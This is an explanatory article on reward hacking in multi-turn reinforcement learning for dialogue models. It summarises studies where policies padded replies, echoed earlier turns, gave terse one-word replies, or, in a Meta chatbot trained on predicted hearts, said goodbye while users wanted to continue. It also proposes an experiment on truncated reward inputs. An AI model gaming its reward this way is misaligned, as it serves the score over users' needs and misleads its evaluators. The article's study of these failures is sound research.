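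Baldo and colleagues tested multi-turn training on one task with one reward model. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes some of the same faults in policies trained against a small generative judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. These policies wrote overlong replies, needlessly reaffirmed details of the conversation and repeated recent turns word for word. Filters and a length-based reward stopped some of these tricks but led to others. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that the researchers did not use for training because of its cost.

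In both studies, the policy earned a higher score by referring to earlier turns. A reward model that gives credit for such references may seem to use the conversation well on a benchmark. During training, however, the policy can earn that credit by repeating earlier turns without acting on them. For example, it might tell the student "You asked for short answers" and then write nine paragraphs.

### Retraining the reward model on its own mistakes

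To correct the reward model, Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new preference pairs from replies to the same conversations. In each pair, the better reply triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, while the worse reply triggered at least one penalty. The researchers added these pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model.

The repair failed. When the policy trained against the new model, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Penalties written during another run with the new model mostly differed from the original ones. One was for single-word replies, such as "Night.", that end a conversation without warmth. The new pairs had trained the reward model to give long, elaborate replies low scores, which may have led it to give very short ones high scores.

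The original reward model scored 78.48% on its test set and the new one 78.61%, so pairwise accuracy did not reveal any of this. A static test contains few examples of the strange replies that a policy finds when it is optimized against a reward model, so two reward models can score about the same and still have different loopholes.

The researchers' method of choosing the better replies may have limited the repair. Each reply had to score well under the original reward model, so the new pairs could remove the listed faults but would tend to preserve that model's other preferences. Pairs newly labelled by psychologists would have been a stronger test of whether better data can solve the problem.

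### Rewards for saying goodbye

A different kind of reward model produced a similar result with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to a reply with a heart, based on the reply, the user's latest prompt and up to ten earlier turns. They used this prediction as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave the heart prediction a different weight in each version and kept the other two reward weights fixed. They tested each version on at least a million user prompts.

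| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Messages containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The chatbot trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in every message, mostly when the user had written something unclear. A goodbye usually follows the user's decision to leave, but this chatbot learned to say it when the user wanted to continue. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

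The conversation history often showed which case applied. In one published example, a user greeted the chatbot partway through a conversation. The reward model had the greeting in its input but gave the higher score to a reply that said it was nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day.

Farewells added very little to the policy's reward. If a farewell doubles the chance of a heart, adding farewells to another 2.1% of messages would raise the rate of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from other changes, such as a warmer tone. A feature can therefore spread during training even when its effect on the reward is small.

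The reward model had also passed a demanding test before training. Its average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained on hearts. The rate did rise after training, so the fault was mainly in the target rather than the predictions. Hearts measure a pleasant ending better than a useful conversation. Han and colleagues had also checked that the predictions depended little on length, and replies did not get longer, but the chatbot could still raise its score with farewells.

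This training was single-turn. The policy wrote four candidate replies to a conversation and learned from the best one, so it lost no later reward by ending the conversation. Averaging scores over a multi-turn rollout would not necessarily prevent early endings. If an ordinary reply scores 1.0 and a farewell scores 2.0 but ends the conversation, an immediate farewell averages 2.0, compared with 1.0 for four ordinary replies.

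Adding up the scores would favour the longer conversation, 4.0 to 2.0. This makes sense for predicted hearts, because the sum is the expected number of hearts in the conversation. It doesn't work for a Bradley-Terry model, because the zero point of its scores is arbitrary. Subtracting 3 from every score changes none of the model's preferences between replies, but the totals become −8 for the four ordinary replies and −1 for the farewell, so the sum would then reward ending the conversation early.

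### Judging each reply next to the rule

Some training methods avoid part of the problem by giving the scorer the early instruction together with the reply. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to play patients, students and chat partners without drifting out of character. For each line the policy writes, a judge receives the description of the character and that line, then answers 1 for consistent or 0 for inconsistent. Over a conversation of T lines:

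consistency = (number of lines consistent with the description) / T

The judge sees the character description with every line, so the reward doesn't depend on how far back the description appeared. Training on rewards of this kind reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. The researchers checked their measures against human judgements, but they also used the character-description measure to evaluate the trained models. Some of the improvement could therefore come from lines that get higher scores from the judge without being more faithful to the character.

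They also defined a reward based on contradictions within the conversation. The judge compares each line with every earlier line by the same speaker and marks it as inconsistent if it contradicts any of them. The judge never has to read a long history at once, but a conversation with 20 lines from the policy needs 190 comparisons.

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) merges everything the user has asked for into one query. The student's merged query might be "Why did the Roman Republic collapse? Answer in at most five sentences." The researchers call the resulting reward a single-turn anchor because it ties the reply in a long conversation to the same model's answer when it receives all the conditions at once.

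The researchers chose this design because models often stick to their earlier answers after the user adds or corrects a condition. When GPT-4o classified failed conversations, it traced over 70% to 90% of the errors to the model's previous replies. The researchers therefore trained only on conversations in which the model was right more often with the merged query than with the original turns.

No learned reward model is involved. The untrained version of the policy reads the merged query and assigns a probability to each token of the reply. If these are p_1 to p_n, the anchor reward is their geometric mean:

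anchor reward = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n)^(1/n)

The full reward is 1 for a correct final answer or 0 for a wrong one, plus the anchor reward divided by the number of replies in the group. Chen and colleagues used this reward to train four small models on school-level mathematics problems, and compared them with models trained only on correctness. The table gives average percentage scores over three tests, in which the user adds conditions to mathematics and coding problems or corrects conditions in mathematics problems.

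| Model | Before training | Correctness only | Correctness and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.9 | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0 | 65.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 73.1 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 47.3 | 49.8 |

Correctness alone produced more than half of the gain for every model, and the anchor added between 1.7 and 5.3 points. The anchor made the result slightly worse on one test, corrected mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-7B. A version trained with the anchor but no answer checking did about as well as the full method, which suggests the anchor could also work for tasks where no program can check the answer.

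The method is less promising for the student's rule. Suppose the untrained model gives every token of reply B a probability of 0.5, except the token that begins the sixth sentence, which gets 0.001. In a reply of 900 tokens, that one token lowers the geometric mean only from 0.500 to 0.497, and ordinary differences in wording between two replies could easily have a larger effect. If the first token of each of the roughly 31 sentences after the fifth got 0.001, the mean would still be 0.40.

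Merging was also easy in these experiments because the researchers had made the conversations by splitting complete problems into parts. In a real conversation, someone or something must first find the conditions and work out which still apply, as with a checklist. Chen and colleagues trained only the last reply of each conversation, so they didn't test what happens when the policy continues from its own rewarded replies.

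Reward hacking can occur even when the judge's input is short. In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions about whole books while it replaced its own working history with notes. The judge only had to compare a brief final answer with a reference answer, yet reward hacking was frequent in early experiments. The researchers added a screen for hedged, ambiguous or overlong answers and withheld the entire reward from any answer that failed it, so a flagged answer could not gain more from a trick than it lost to the penalty.

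### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary only how much of the history a learned reward model receives while a policy trains against it. The claim that a policy will exploit truncation in particular is therefore an inference. The window argument shows that a policy has an incentive to do so, and the counselling and chatbot studies show that policies exploit other weaknesses in learned rewards, but those studies did not measure how often late replies broke rules set early in the conversation.

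The closest comparison is in *History-Aware Cross-Attention Reinforcement* (Kiruluta, Lemos and Burity, 2025), which computes the reward from the policy's own attention. The reward is higher when the policy attends to important words in its input and concentrates its attention, and lower when it repeats phrases. Extending this reward from the latest prompt to the whole conversation improved coherence by 2% and consistency by 3% on a set of 5,000 dialogues. These gains fit the window argument, but the extended version also added a penalty for repeating the history and combined rewards over several turns, so the longer window may not explain all of the improvement. A reward computed from attention may also behave quite differently from one learned from preferences.

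Huang and colleagues found that many messages in ordinary chats need little history, so the effect could be too rare to notice there. They also suggest that multi-turn reinforcement learning could help models avoid carrying over errors from their earlier replies. That is compatible with the counselling results, since a policy could learn to correct its mistakes and still pick up habits that the reward model scores highly.

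To test the effect of truncation, researchers could start with conversations like the student's, each with a rule in the first message that a program can check. They would first confirm that the reward model applies such rules when it receives them. They would then train two copies of the same policy against that reward model, which would receive the full history in one run and only the last five exchanges in the other. Counting sentences in late replies would show whether each policy still followed the rule, and conversations without a rule would show whether replies had become longer in general. If only the policy trained with the full history followed the rule, truncation would be the cause. If neither did, the reward model's preference for long replies would have outweighed the rule even when the rule was in its input.
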